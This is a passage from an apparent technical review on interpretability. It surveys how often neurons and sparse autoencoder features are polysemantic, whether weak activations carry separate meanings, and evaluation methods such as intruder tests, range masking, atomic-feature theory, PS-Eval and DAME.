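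This is the related-cases view applied to neurons, and it has the same problem of hindsight. But observing training provides a check that a finished dictionary doesn't. The proposed path gains some support if a neuron starts responding to "diy" before "do it yourself", and loses some if the order is reversed. Cammarata says the pattern holds wherever they have watched neurons grow.

The essay also answers the argument that a model with too few neurons must pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata trained improved versions of the Inception v1 image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models behave the same way, having too few neurons would lead to broad meanings rather than unrelated ones.

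### Sorting a neuron's behaviour into modes

Tigges and colleagues study what a neuron does rather than whether the texts that activate it look alike. For an important firing, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. They then group these small circuits into modes. Two passages on different topics belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both.

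They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Most of the neurons they examined had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their appendix includes a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. A reader might connect the two through the state's weather or the shared ending "-ado", and could argue either way about whether they form one concept. Tracing the circuits avoids this argument. But a short label for the neuron would probably be "Colorado", which would fit nearly all the important firings but leave out the tornado mode.

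How often researchers see a rare mode depends on the text they sample. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a concern about the choice of prompts in both studies, since one purpose of interpretability is to predict how models behave in unfamiliar situations.

The labels themselves did well in three tests:

- A judge that had only the label could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.
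- Activations simulated from the label repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that such a repair could achieve. This applied only where the neuron fired strongly.
- Researchers' agents used the labels to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is easier to reach than it sounds, because a label such as "US states" would separate a Colorado neuron's passages from random text almost as well as "Colorado" would. To find a secondary meaning, one would need to check the label against passages where the neuron fires but the label does not apply.

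*DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into subunits, describes a neuron in the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3 that had a high automated interpretation score (0.93) even though it responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Another neuron responds to web styling and conversational prose, and a third to passages on chemistry, biology and software. The method divided each of the three into about 20 subunits, and the labeled subunits had narrower patterns, such as sports scores and cell biology. Three illustrative neurons are not enough to establish how common this is, and the model has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the one Cammarata audited.

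Tigges and colleagues also zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This is close to the test needed to assess the noise view, because it removes weak activations on each token and keeps strong ones, whichever neurons they belong to. It shows that the model works nearly as well on ordinary text without most weak neuron activations, though the result may not hold as well elsewhere.

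inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The original test had also left one expert untouched that runs on every token. With that expert included, the share kept in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was about 18%, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. The study has yet to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

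### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by its effect. Each neuron $n$ has a fixed output vector $w_n$, and the MLP adds to the residual stream

$$\Delta^{\text{MLP}} = \sum_n a_n\, w_n$$

where $a_n$ is the neuron's activation on the token. The text determines the size and sign of $a_n$ but can't change the direction of $w_n$. To read that vector, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian describes how a small change at one layer would alter a later one, and the lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to estimate which concepts a vector represents. Anthropic notes that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average.

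With this method, Shone and Dunlap sampled individual contributions by neurons and found that about 1% or fewer added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still add unrelated concepts at different times, so this does not mean that at most 1% of neurons are polysemantic.

Suppose the neuron from the earlier example fires positively on 600 tokens about recipes and negatively on 400 about court cases. On recipes it adds a positive multiple of $w_n$, which makes "oven" more likely. On court cases it adds a positive multiple of $-w_n$, which makes "jury" more likely. The neuron has two unrelated meanings, but it adds only one concept on each of the 1,000 tokens, so it contributes nothing to the 1%. If every neuron in a model behaved this way, the count would be zero.

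The finding is also compatible with a neuron responding to unrelated inputs. The neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author has one meaning if judged by its output, but two if judged by the texts that activate it. It affects the model only when its activation is negative, so it always pushes in the same direction. Its automated label doesn't mention "John" because the label describes only the text that activates the neuron.

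In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

Even if most neurons are clean, a single neuron may be too small a unit. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together. One group of six, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing all six changes most predictions substantially. A test that switches off one neuron at a time would miss what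 the group does.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of such groups, each with at most 128 neurons. For 10.3% of new prompts, a group could account for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction. When they required this for at least twelve layers, the figure was 3.3%. The remaining prompts may involve computations that no small group of neurons carries out, or the search may have missed the right groups.

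### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg defend sparse autoencoders in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that features look arbitrary because most dictionaries are too small or allow too few active features, and that larger ones converge on a fixed set. Their starting assumption is that a model's vector is a sum of atoms:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

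Each $a_i$ is a fixed direction, and at most $K$ of the $M$ strengths $z_i(x)$ are above zero for any input. The directions must also be distinct enough for the vector to determine the strengths. Peng and colleagues prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, any other dictionary that fits exactly with fewer features must use at least twice as many features at once on some inputs.

They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person needs to describe a tree on its own, which then takes "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been more efficient.

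Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom. For these, the paper proves a "recovery principle": a nearly optimal dictionary of $m$ features approximately recovers every atom that satisfies

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

where $p_i$ is how often atom $i$ occurs, $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall in proportion to $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is proportional to $1/m$, and the number of atoms that the theorem guarantees grows only with $\sqrt{m}$. A dictionary 32 times as large would gain a factor of less than six. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than this.

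The principle leads to three predictions, which the researchers tested on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many features of a small dictionary reappear in all larger ones | Compare dictionaries of 4,096 features with the five larger sizes | 72.6% (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) had a match at every size |
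| Dictionaries trained on different texts share features | Compare dictionaries of 16,384 features from five bodies of text | 26–59% matched, against at most 15% for principal components |
| Large dictionaries contain both general and specific features | Detect word prefixes, places and species at several levels | Average detection was best at 65,536 or 131,072 features |

Principal components, the baseline in the second test, are the directions along which the data vary most. They depend heavily on the data, so the comparison makes it less likely that the matches merely reflect similar training texts.

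These matches are better evidence that the features are stable than that they are atomic. A feature that mixes two perpendicular concepts equally has a cosine of about 0.707 with each, which is just enough to match a pure feature for either one. Dictionaries trained the same way might also learn the same mixtures. The paper repeats its comparison at other thresholds, but a mixture that every dictionary learned would pass even a strict one.

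A feature in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 is more relevant to secondary meanings. It fires on the word "transform", on the Transformers toy and film franchise, on electrical transformers and on geometric operations such as reflections. Peng and colleagues call it a "molecule", a mixture of several atoms, and show that its decoder direction can be written as a sum of directions from the dictionary of 131,072. In that larger dictionary, separate features respond to the franchise and to electrical transformers. If most polysemantic features are like this one, their secondary meanings are real concepts that a larger dictionary would separate.

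The theory offers a similar explanation for why features for San Francisco landmarks lie close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They may all contain a shared component for the region, which should get its own feature in a dictionary that allows enough active features. In the Gemini dictionaries, the median cosine between features for different two-letter prefixes fell from 0.144 at 32,768 features to 0.008 at 131,072. If the landmark features separated in the same way, the bridge feature should respond less to Alcatraz. That would be evidence against interpreting its response to Alcatraz as a marginal case of the bridge.

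This seems to contradict Leask and colleagues, who found that larger dictionaries contain more compound features. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Their largest dictionary has 128 features for each of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, whereas the largest Gemini dictionary has about 43 per dimension. The limit on active features may matter more. In the Gemini dictionaries, a general feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. This decline disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest. Compound features could therefore also result from too low an L0. A meta-SAE study could test this by varying L0 at a fixed dictionary size.

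Peng and colleagues also studied a different type of model, an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, usually for search or comparing texts. A language model's residual stream has a vector for every token, which later layers use to predict the next token. They name residual streams as a natural next step, so their results don't yet cover the features that most of this debate is about.

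The assumption that vectors are sums of atoms is also disputed. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two vectors that each steer a language model towards one task. When added together, they steer it towards a third, unrelated task. If directions always stood for fixed concepts, the sum should have carried both original concepts. But Hewitt trained the vectors to have this property, and ordinary text may never produce vectors like them, so the result is a stronger warning about steering than about describing a model's normal activity.

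### From neurons to features

Most of the neuron findings don't transfer directly to sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata's 90%, the modes and the 1% are figures for neurons, and researchers have not yet published the same counts for features. Many of the dictionaries in this debate also describe the residual stream, where the pressure to compress is greater. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, residual stream features could pick up weak responses from overlapping directions even if neurons don't.

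The sparsity result has no close counterpart for features either. Keeping 7.8% of activations is a large reduction for a neuron layer. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, however, fewer than 300 of the 34 million features, or less than 0.001%, are active on an average token. Training the dictionary has already removed most of the activity that the neuron test removed, so a feature's remaining weak activations may matter more than a neuron's.

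Interpreting units by their output would be the easiest method to transfer from neurons to features. Like a neuron, a feature adds one fixed vector, though it adds it to the reconstruction rather than to the model itself. Because a feature's activation is never negative, it can't add opposite vectors at different times as a neuron can, so it would be more informative to count the concepts it adds at once. The share of features that add more than one might well exceed 1%. In the first-letter experiments, for example, the feature that fires only on forms of "short" also adds "starts with S" every time it fires.

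## Whether a feature's meaning changes with activation strength

The views described so far disagree most about weak activations, so comparing a feature's weak and strong examples should help decide between them. The specificity study of Claude 3 Sonnet found that labels fit weaker examples less well, but that could be because the labels are flawed. Newer tests avoid labels, either by comparing the examples directly or by suppressing a unit only at certain activation strengths.

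### What each view predicts

We can sort a feature's activations into deciles by strength and compare the passages across deciles. If the feature stands for a single concept that is either present or absent, passages from all the deciles should look alike. If the concept comes in degrees, as with the hypothetical "anger" feature, passages from neighbouring deciles should look alike, and the difference should grow steadily with the distance between deciles.

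If a feature has a secondary meaning at lower strengths, its meaning should change suddenly as activation strength falls. In the worked example of bridges and monuments, the only change is between the fourth and fifth deciles. If weak activations are noise, the strong deciles should contain similar passages, while passages in the weak deciles should have nothing in common with those or with each other.

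If training mixes concepts, either of the last two patterns could result. A feature that merges two concepts would have a coherent second meaning, but one that contains small parts of many concepts, as in the experiments where L0 was too low, would have scattered weak examples.

An intruder test can measure these differences. A judge sees five passages, four from one group and one from another, and tries to pick the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The table shows the expected results for three versions of the test.

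| Weak activations are | Four weak passages and one on which the feature does not fire | Four strong passages and one weak | Four weak passages and one strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same all-or-nothing concept | High | 20% | 20% |
| Lower degrees of one concept | High | Above 20%, rising with distance | The same as with four strong |
| A separate second meaning | High | High, with a jump at the boundary | High |
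| Noise | 20% | High | 20% or lower |

### When the feature does not fire on the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, ran these tests on dictionaries for SmolLM2, a language model with only 135 million parameters. They trained four Top-K dictionaries on the outputs of the MLPs in layers 9, 15, 21 and 27, with 32 features active on each token. In the basic test, four passages of 32 tokens come from the same decile of one feature's activations, with the activating tokens highlighted. A fifth passage activates other features but not this one, and has random tokens highlighted so that the highlighting doesn't reveal which passage it is.

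The two researchers were the human judges. They answered 10 to 20 questions for each of 56 features, in random order and without knowing the decile. Their average accuracy was 65% overall and 78% in the highest deciles. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. An expanded version of the study, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), used 105 features and found an average of 64%. Scores from an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, agreed well with the human scores, though people usually found the features somewhat easier to interpret.

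Accuracy was lower for weaker activations, by up to 20%, but stayed well above chance even in the weakest decile. So weak activations can't all be noise, at least in these dictionaries. These are Top-K dictionaries, so the test doesn't cover the weakest activations in an ordinary ReLU dictionary.

Accuracy above chance is still compatible with a lot of noise. Suppose that half of a decile's passages fit one concept and the rest fit nothing, and that the judge always recognises the passages that fit. If all four fit, the judge finds the intruder. If one is a stray, the judge has to choose between two odd passages, and if two are strays, between three. With three or four strays, no group is visible and the judge guesses among all five. The expected accuracy is

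$$\tfrac{1}{16}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{4}{16}\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac{6}{16}\cdot\tfrac13 + \tfrac{5}{16}\cdot\tfrac15 = 0.375$$

or nearly twice chance. With 80% of the passages fitting, accuracy would be 67%.

A second meaning, by contrast, lowers the score only slightly. If half of the passages in a decile are about bridges and half about monuments, the judge finds the intruder when all four share a topic or when they split two and two, because only the intruder has a topic of its own. In a three-to-one split, the judge can't tell the odd passage from the intruder. The expected accuracy is 75%, close to what people achieved in the highest deciles. The basic test can therefore show that weak examples have something in common, but not whether they share it with the strong ones.

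Paulo and Belrose also report that the most interpretable features, those with an average accuracy above 80%, stayed above 75% in the low deciles. This is partly because they selected the group by average accuracy. A feature that scored 20% in three deciles and 100% in the other seven would average 76% and be excluded. Accuracy in the less interpretable groups fell more sharply from the strongest decile to the weakest.

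### When the intruder comes from another decile

In the next test, the feature fires on all five passages, but four come from one activation decile and the intruder from another. The judge was Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B, and the 2026 version gives the number of features as 3,700. The judge identified the intruder 51% of the time when the four passages came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, but only about 13% of the time in the reverse case. When the four came from a low decile, accuracy essentially never rose above chance, whichever decile the intruder came from.

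If most features were both all-or-nothing and monosemantic, passages from different deciles would be interchangeable and accuracy would stay near 20% for every pair. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both. The average accuracy of 51% doesn't quite prove this, because a judge that was always right on 39% of the features and guessed on the rest would get the same average. But a judge is unlikely to be always right. If the judge's accuracy on features with a visible difference was at most 78%, the human score for strong passages in the easier test, then at least 53% of features must have a visible difference between their strongest and weakest deciles.

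Passages that activate a feature at different strengths can differ visibly without differing in meaning. For example, the day-of-the-week features in GPT-2 Small fire less strongly on abbreviations, so a judge could use the spelling alone to find the intruder. A result from Paulo and Belrose suggests that such cues matter. They also compared passages with a small embedding model, which could hardly distinguish most deciles. They suspect that the activating token carries much of the information about strength and that the surrounding text is similar across deciles. In the 2026 version, an embedding model trained for the task did better, but even for distant deciles it reached at most 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

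The low score in the reverse case is harder to explain. If strength measured degree on a single scale, one furious passage among four mildly annoyed ones should be as easy to spot as one mildly annoyed passage among four furious ones. If the feature instead had a second meaning at low strengths, accuracy should also be high in both directions, since one bridge stands out among four monuments. Neither account predicts a score below chance. Such a score means that the judge tended to avoid the strong passage. A judge who ruled it out in about a third of cases and guessed at random in the rest would score 13%.

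The judge's behaviour makes sense if weak passages differ from the strong ones in many different ways. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) gives an example from a dictionary of 6,144 features for a model that sorts news stories. One feature fires at up to about 8 on the Space Shuttle. At activations between 1.94 and 2.82, it fires on space probes, the private craft SpaceShipOne, Star Trek fans, the "uss enterprise", and the word "shuttled" in a story that isn't about space. The probes are related to the Shuttle by subject and "shuttled" only by the word, so they have almost nothing in common with each other.

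If the strongest example is at the centre and each weak one is at distance 1 from it, in directions at right angles to one another, then the weak examples are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart. Each weak example is therefore closer to the strongest one than to any other weak example, so a judge looking for the passage farthest from the rest will never choose the strongest. The weak responses of the hypothetical "Einstein" feature to Marie Curie and Beethoven fit this pattern.

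Noise can produce the same asymmetry. Suppose 39% of the weakest passages are strays and the rest look just like strong ones. When the judge sees four strong passages and one weak intruder, it finds the intruder every time it is a stray and otherwise guesses, so its accuracy is 51%. In the reverse case, at least one of the four weak passages is usually a stray, and the judge picks it instead of the strong intruder, so accuracy falls to about 3%. If the strays were concentrated in half of the features, accuracy in the reverse case would be about 10%, close to the measured 13%.

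These are averages over thousands of features, from one AI judge, so a minority of features could still have a clean second meaning or a true scale. Paulo and Belrose expect that some perfect scales exist. In another of Kerrigan and colleagues' examples, the concept gets broader as activation weakens. The feature fires most strongly on nuclear weapons and, at about two-thirds of that strength, on troops, threats and attacks. They say it is common for a feature to have a clear focus at its strongest activations and noisier activations below, but they don't say how common.

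### Suppressing a range of strengths in neurons

An intervention can test more directly whether a unit's weak and strong activations represent different concepts. If they do, suppressing only the weak activations should remove their concept and leave the other intact.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tried this on neurons, though they use the word for any single coordinate of a layer's output vector, not only for units inside an MLP. Their concepts are the categories in standard classification datasets. AG News, for example, sorts news stories into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, and DBpedia sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 types. For each neuron and category, they recorded the activations and found that these roughly followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They then assigned the category the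 range

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

which contains about 99% of its activations. To remove a category, they took the 30% or 50% of neurons that were most active on it. They either set those neurons to zero on every input or did so only when an activation fell within the category's range.

The table shows how many percentage points each method reduced accuracy by. GPT-2 was fine-tuned on the task, while Llama-3.2-3B was given only a few examples in its prompt.

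| Model and dataset | Target category, neurons off | Target category, range only | Other categories, neurons off | Other categories, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBpedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Suppressing only a range of activations thus removed the target category about as well as turning the neurons off completely, and it did less damage to the other categories. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. For AG News, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 when a range was suppressed and to 12.8 when the neurons were off.

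The method also worked for narrower concepts. When Haider and colleagues targeted the pronoun "they" in Llama, switching neurons off lowered the score by 50 points on "they" and 40 points on the other pronouns. Suppressing the activation range lowered the score by 61 points on "they" and 9 points on the others.

However, some of this benefit would appear even if the ranges did not have separate meanings, because suppressing only some activations usually does less damage than suppressing all of them. A fairer control would suppress a different range that contains the same number of activations.

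The range is wide enough to include many activations from nearby categories. If another category has the same spread and a mean one standard deviation away, the range includes 93% of its activations. At two standard deviations it includes 69%, and at three, 31%. The good results for GPT-2 therefore suggest that the categories were far apart in many of its neurons, perhaps because fine-tuning trained the model to distinguish them. On DBpedia, 67% of the pairs of categories overlapped by less than a quarter in GPT-2, compared with 27% in Llama.

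In Llama, 42% of emotion pairs overlapped by more than three-quarters and only 4% by less than a quarter, which seems inconsistent with the paper's description of the overlap as minimal. In GPT-2, the categories also overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate only around layers 5 and 6. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) summarises similar earlier findings that a neuron's meanings overlap across its range of activations instead of each having its own segment, and that the segments become more uniform as activation rises.

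Haider and colleagues also read passages from different parts of a category's activation range. For a neuron associated with Business, passages near the mean covered ordinary business news, those at the upper end leaned towards technology, and those at the lower end leaned towards World and Sports. But Gemini Pro, the AI judge that described these passages, knew the category labels and which end of the range each passage came from. One passage at the lower end is about the fashion company Coach joining the S&P 500, which has no obvious connection to sport other than the company's name.

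### Suppressing a range of strengths in features

Features should be a better test case, since researchers train them to be more specific than neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared Gemma-2-2B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with public dictionaries for each. To measure how well a unit's activations separate $k$ categories, they used the score

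$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar f) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the distribution of the unit's activations on category $i$, $\bar f$ is the average of these distributions, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For example, suppose a feature fires weakly on 80% of monument passages and strongly on the rest, but strongly on 80% of bridge passages and weakly on the rest. The entropy of the average is 1 bit and that of each category is 0.72, so the score is $\sqrt{0.28} \approx 0.53$. A cut-off between weak and strong would identify the topic 80% of the time.

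On AG News, the average score was 0.37 for Gemma's neurons, 0.65 for a dictionary of about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one of about 65,000. At a given size, dictionaries with a lower L0 scored higher. But a unit also gets a score of 1 if it fires on only one category. A dictionary can therefore score well because many of its features don't fire on most categories, even if none of them fires at different strengths for different concepts.

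Fereidouni and colleagues then tested several ways to remove a category. Full masking sets the chosen features to zero, and range masking does so only within the range of $2.5\sigma$ on either side of the mean. A method of their own, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), estimates how likely it is that an activation of strength $x$ comes from the target category $i$:

$$\pi_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_m f_m(x)}$$

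Within the same range, it multiplies the activation by $1 - \pi_i(x)$. If an activation strength is three times as common for the target as for all the other categories together, $\pi_i$ is 0.75 and a quarter of the activation remains. An older method, AURA, weakens each feature by the same factor at every strength, and that factor depends on how well the feature identifies the target.

The next table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with the dictionary of 65,000 features and an L0 of 93. The first task is naming a word's part of speech, and the second is AG News.

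| Method | Treats strengths differently | Part of speech, target / others | AG News, target / others | Rise in perplexity, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | No | 67.6 / 67.6 | 67.4 / 7.1 | 4.76 |
| Range masking | Yes | 67.6 / 62.4 | 67.2 / 8.5 | 0.54 |
| APP | Yes | 58.1 / 27.8 | 62.4 / 2.2 | 0.23 |
| AURA | No | 61.5 / 20.9 | 59.3 / 1.5 | 0.59 |

Full and range masking act on the same features, so comparing them isolates the effect of activation strength. Fereidouni and colleagues measure precision by subtracting the average loss on other categories from the loss on the target category. Across four dictionaries for Gemma and five datasets, range masking was more precise than full masking in 18 of 20 comparisons, but only by about six points on average. The advantage was about nine points in the two dictionaries with a higher L0 and four in the two with a lower one. We would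 expect this if features in sparser dictionaries had less to separate by strength.

AURA provides stronger evidence against separate ranges. It doesn't use the strength of the individual activation, yet it was more precise than APP in 13 of the 20 comparisons. Most of the precision must come from choosing the right features and how much to weaken each one, rather than from treating weak and strong activations of the same feature differently. The separation score supports the same conclusion, because its correlation with precision was almost as high for full masking (0.66) as for the partial methods (0.77).

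APP has a clear advantage in perplexity, and range masking also does much less harm than full masking. In a separate test on DBpedia, Haider and colleagues switched off 81 features of a 16,000-feature dictionary, which raised perplexity by 9.5. Suppressing them only within their ranges raised it by less than 1. So these features must often fire at other strengths on ordinary text, and removing those activations makes the model's predictions worse.

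Activation strengths outside a concept's range don't necessarily stand for other concepts. In their main experiments on GPT-2 and Llama, Haider and colleagues recorded activations at the token where the model is about to name the category. If the features' ranges also come from that position, they were measured in a situation that rarely occurs in ordinary text, and a feature might fire at a different strength elsewhere with the same meaning. Fereidouni and colleagues likewise intervened only in the last layer, just before the model produces its answer.

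They also looked at individual sentences with mixed topics. One, about Microsoft and Dell winning an Air Force contract, counts as Business but is also about technology. A feature from the larger dictionary activated on it at 61.7, which is within the usual range for Business but shifted towards the range for Sci/Tech. They interpret this as a sign that the feature mainly tracks one topic but is also sensitive to another.

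But the same feature fired at 62.2 on a World story about a hurricane, so we can't tell from a strength of about 62 which of the two topics is present. A feature from the smaller dictionary also fired almost equally on the Microsoft story (20.1) and a report about doping at the Olympics (20.2). These values fit better with a feature that responds to some property all news stories have in varying amounts than with one that has a separate range of strengths for each topic.

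### Which predictions survive

No account in its simplest form fits the typical feature. A judge can often tell the strongest decile from the weakest, which would not happen if concepts were all-or-nothing. However, the judge can only pick out a weak passage among strong ones, not a strong passage among weak ones. Neither a single scale nor a separate second meaning would produce that asymmetry, and interventions on features give little sign that different strengths carry different concepts. The weakest deciles also score above chance in the basic test, so they are not pure noise. Each account may still describe some features. For example, the number-word features in Gemma-2-2b fit a single scale well.

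Two possibilities remain for the typical feature. Its weak examples may all be related to its main concept, each in a different way, or some may be ordinary examples of the concept while others are unrelated to it. The intruder tests can't separate these possibilities because they don't test whether a particular weak passage is related to the strong ones. A test that did could show the judge three strong passages and ask which of two others is related to them. One would be a weak passage from the same feature, and the other would be a passage on which the feature does not fire. If the weak passages are all related, the judge should choose correctly for nearly all of them. If 39% are unrelated, accuracy should be no higher than about 80%, because the judge can only guess on those.

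## How many features are polysemantic, and which ones

The share of sparse autoencoder features that are polysemantic depends on how researchers measure polysemanticity, how finely they divide text into concepts, and which features they sample, so there is no single right figure.

Estimates of how many features are polysemantic depend heavily on the measure. In Paulo and Belrose's basic intruder test, about two-thirds of the features lack a clear meaning if the cutoff is a score above 80%, but only one in seven does if 30% is enough.

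How features are sampled can matter just as much. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features. Ten are polysemantic and each fires on half of all tokens, while the other 990 are monosemantic and each fires on 1%. In a uniform random sample of features, about 1% will be polysemantic. But on an average token, about a third of the active features (5 of 14.9) are polysemantic. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that averages over uniformly sampled features can mislead in this way.

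### Separating the senses of a word

Word senses are one ready-made way to divide text into concepts. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used them to build a test called PS-Eval, which has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. For each sentence, the test finds the feature that fires most strongly on the word. Ideally, this feature is the same when the meanings match and different when they don't.

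One pair of sentences contrasts astronauts walking in outer "space" with the "space" between someone's teeth. In GPT-2 Small, the top feature for the first sentence promotes words such as "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". The top feature for the second promotes "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". However, "shuttle" also ranks sixth among the words the second feature promotes, so the features do not separate the two senses completely.

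A dictionary whose features fired at random would do well on half of this test. Its top feature would nearly always change between sentences, so it would separate nearly all the pairs with different meanings. Minegishi and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score, which drops if the top feature changes when the meaning does not. Ordinary ReLU dictionaries had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then Top-K. Wider dictionaries were more accurate, up to about 64 features per model dimension. Dictionaries for the later layers separated different meanings better, even though their reconstructions were worse.

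The ranking of dictionary types may not hold in other settings. The Top-K dictionaries kept between 96 and 384 features active per token in a model with only 768 dimensions, so they were much less sparse than most dictionaries discussed above. By default, the researchers also trained on sentences from the dataset used for the test, which is far narrower than ordinary training text.

PS-Eval also doesn't measure what share of features is polysemantic, because it checks only which feature fires most strongly on a word. A feature that fires most strongly for both senses of "space" may just detect the word, and if the strongest feature differs between the senses, each of the two may still fire on unrelated subjects elsewhere. The result also depends on how the dataset divides meanings. The dataset counts "an open space in the jungle" and the space between teeth as the same sense, so a dictionary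 with separate features for clearings and small gaps would score lower for making a reasonable distinction.

### Dominance and the ranking test

Zhang and Wang compare the features that account for most of a dictionary's activity with the rest. They define the dominance of feature $i$ on token $x$ as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

A feature's dominance on a token is its share of the total activation, so three features that fire at 6, 3 and 1 have dominance 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its mean dominance is the average over all tokens, which reflects both how often and how strongly it fires. A feature that supplies half of the activation on 1% of tokens has the same mean dominance as one that supplies 0.5% on every token. In the median dictionary, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on a token, although the dictionaries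 had thousands of features.

Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) sorts features by mean dominance, divides them into four equal groups and samples 20 from each. For each sampled feature, a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, writes a short label based on the 20 passages that activate the feature most. The same model is then given only the label and three new passages, one each from a high, a middle and a low group of activations, with the most active token highlighted. It ranks the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and the ranking counts as correct only if the whole order is right. Random guessing would be correct one time in six, or about 17%.

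The low group may include passages on which the feature doesn't fire. If so, scores of around 60% could mostly reflect the ability to tell whether the feature fires at all, since a judge that always recognised the passage where it doesn't fire but couldn't tell high from middle would score 50%. Such passages may be rare, because a feature had to fire on at least 80 passages to enter the test, but Zhang and Wang don't report how many there were.

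The test covered more than 600 autoencoders and more than 28,000 features. On average, the judge ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The judge was less accurate on the dominant quarter in 65.2% of the autoencoders. The table shows the results by autoencoder type, including P-anneal, a ReLU variant that gradually changes its activity penalty during training.

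| Type | Most dominant quarter (%) | Least dominant quarter (%) | Most dominant minus the other three (points) | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 69.9 | −5.9 | Yes |
| Top-K | 59.2 | 64.6 | −5.1 | Yes |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | 66.5 | −4.0 | Yes |
| P-anneal | 67.1 | 72.3 | −3.2 | Borderline (p = 0.05) |
| ReLU | 60.5 | 62.1 | −1.1 | Yes |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | 58.0 | +1.1 | No |
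| Gated | 60.8 | 60.6 | +1.7 | No |

Zhang and Wang suggest that the two exceptions may result from poor training settings. Half of the Gated dictionaries had more than 1,383 features active per token, typically more than the number of dimensions they were reconstructing. With so many features active, none is very dominant.

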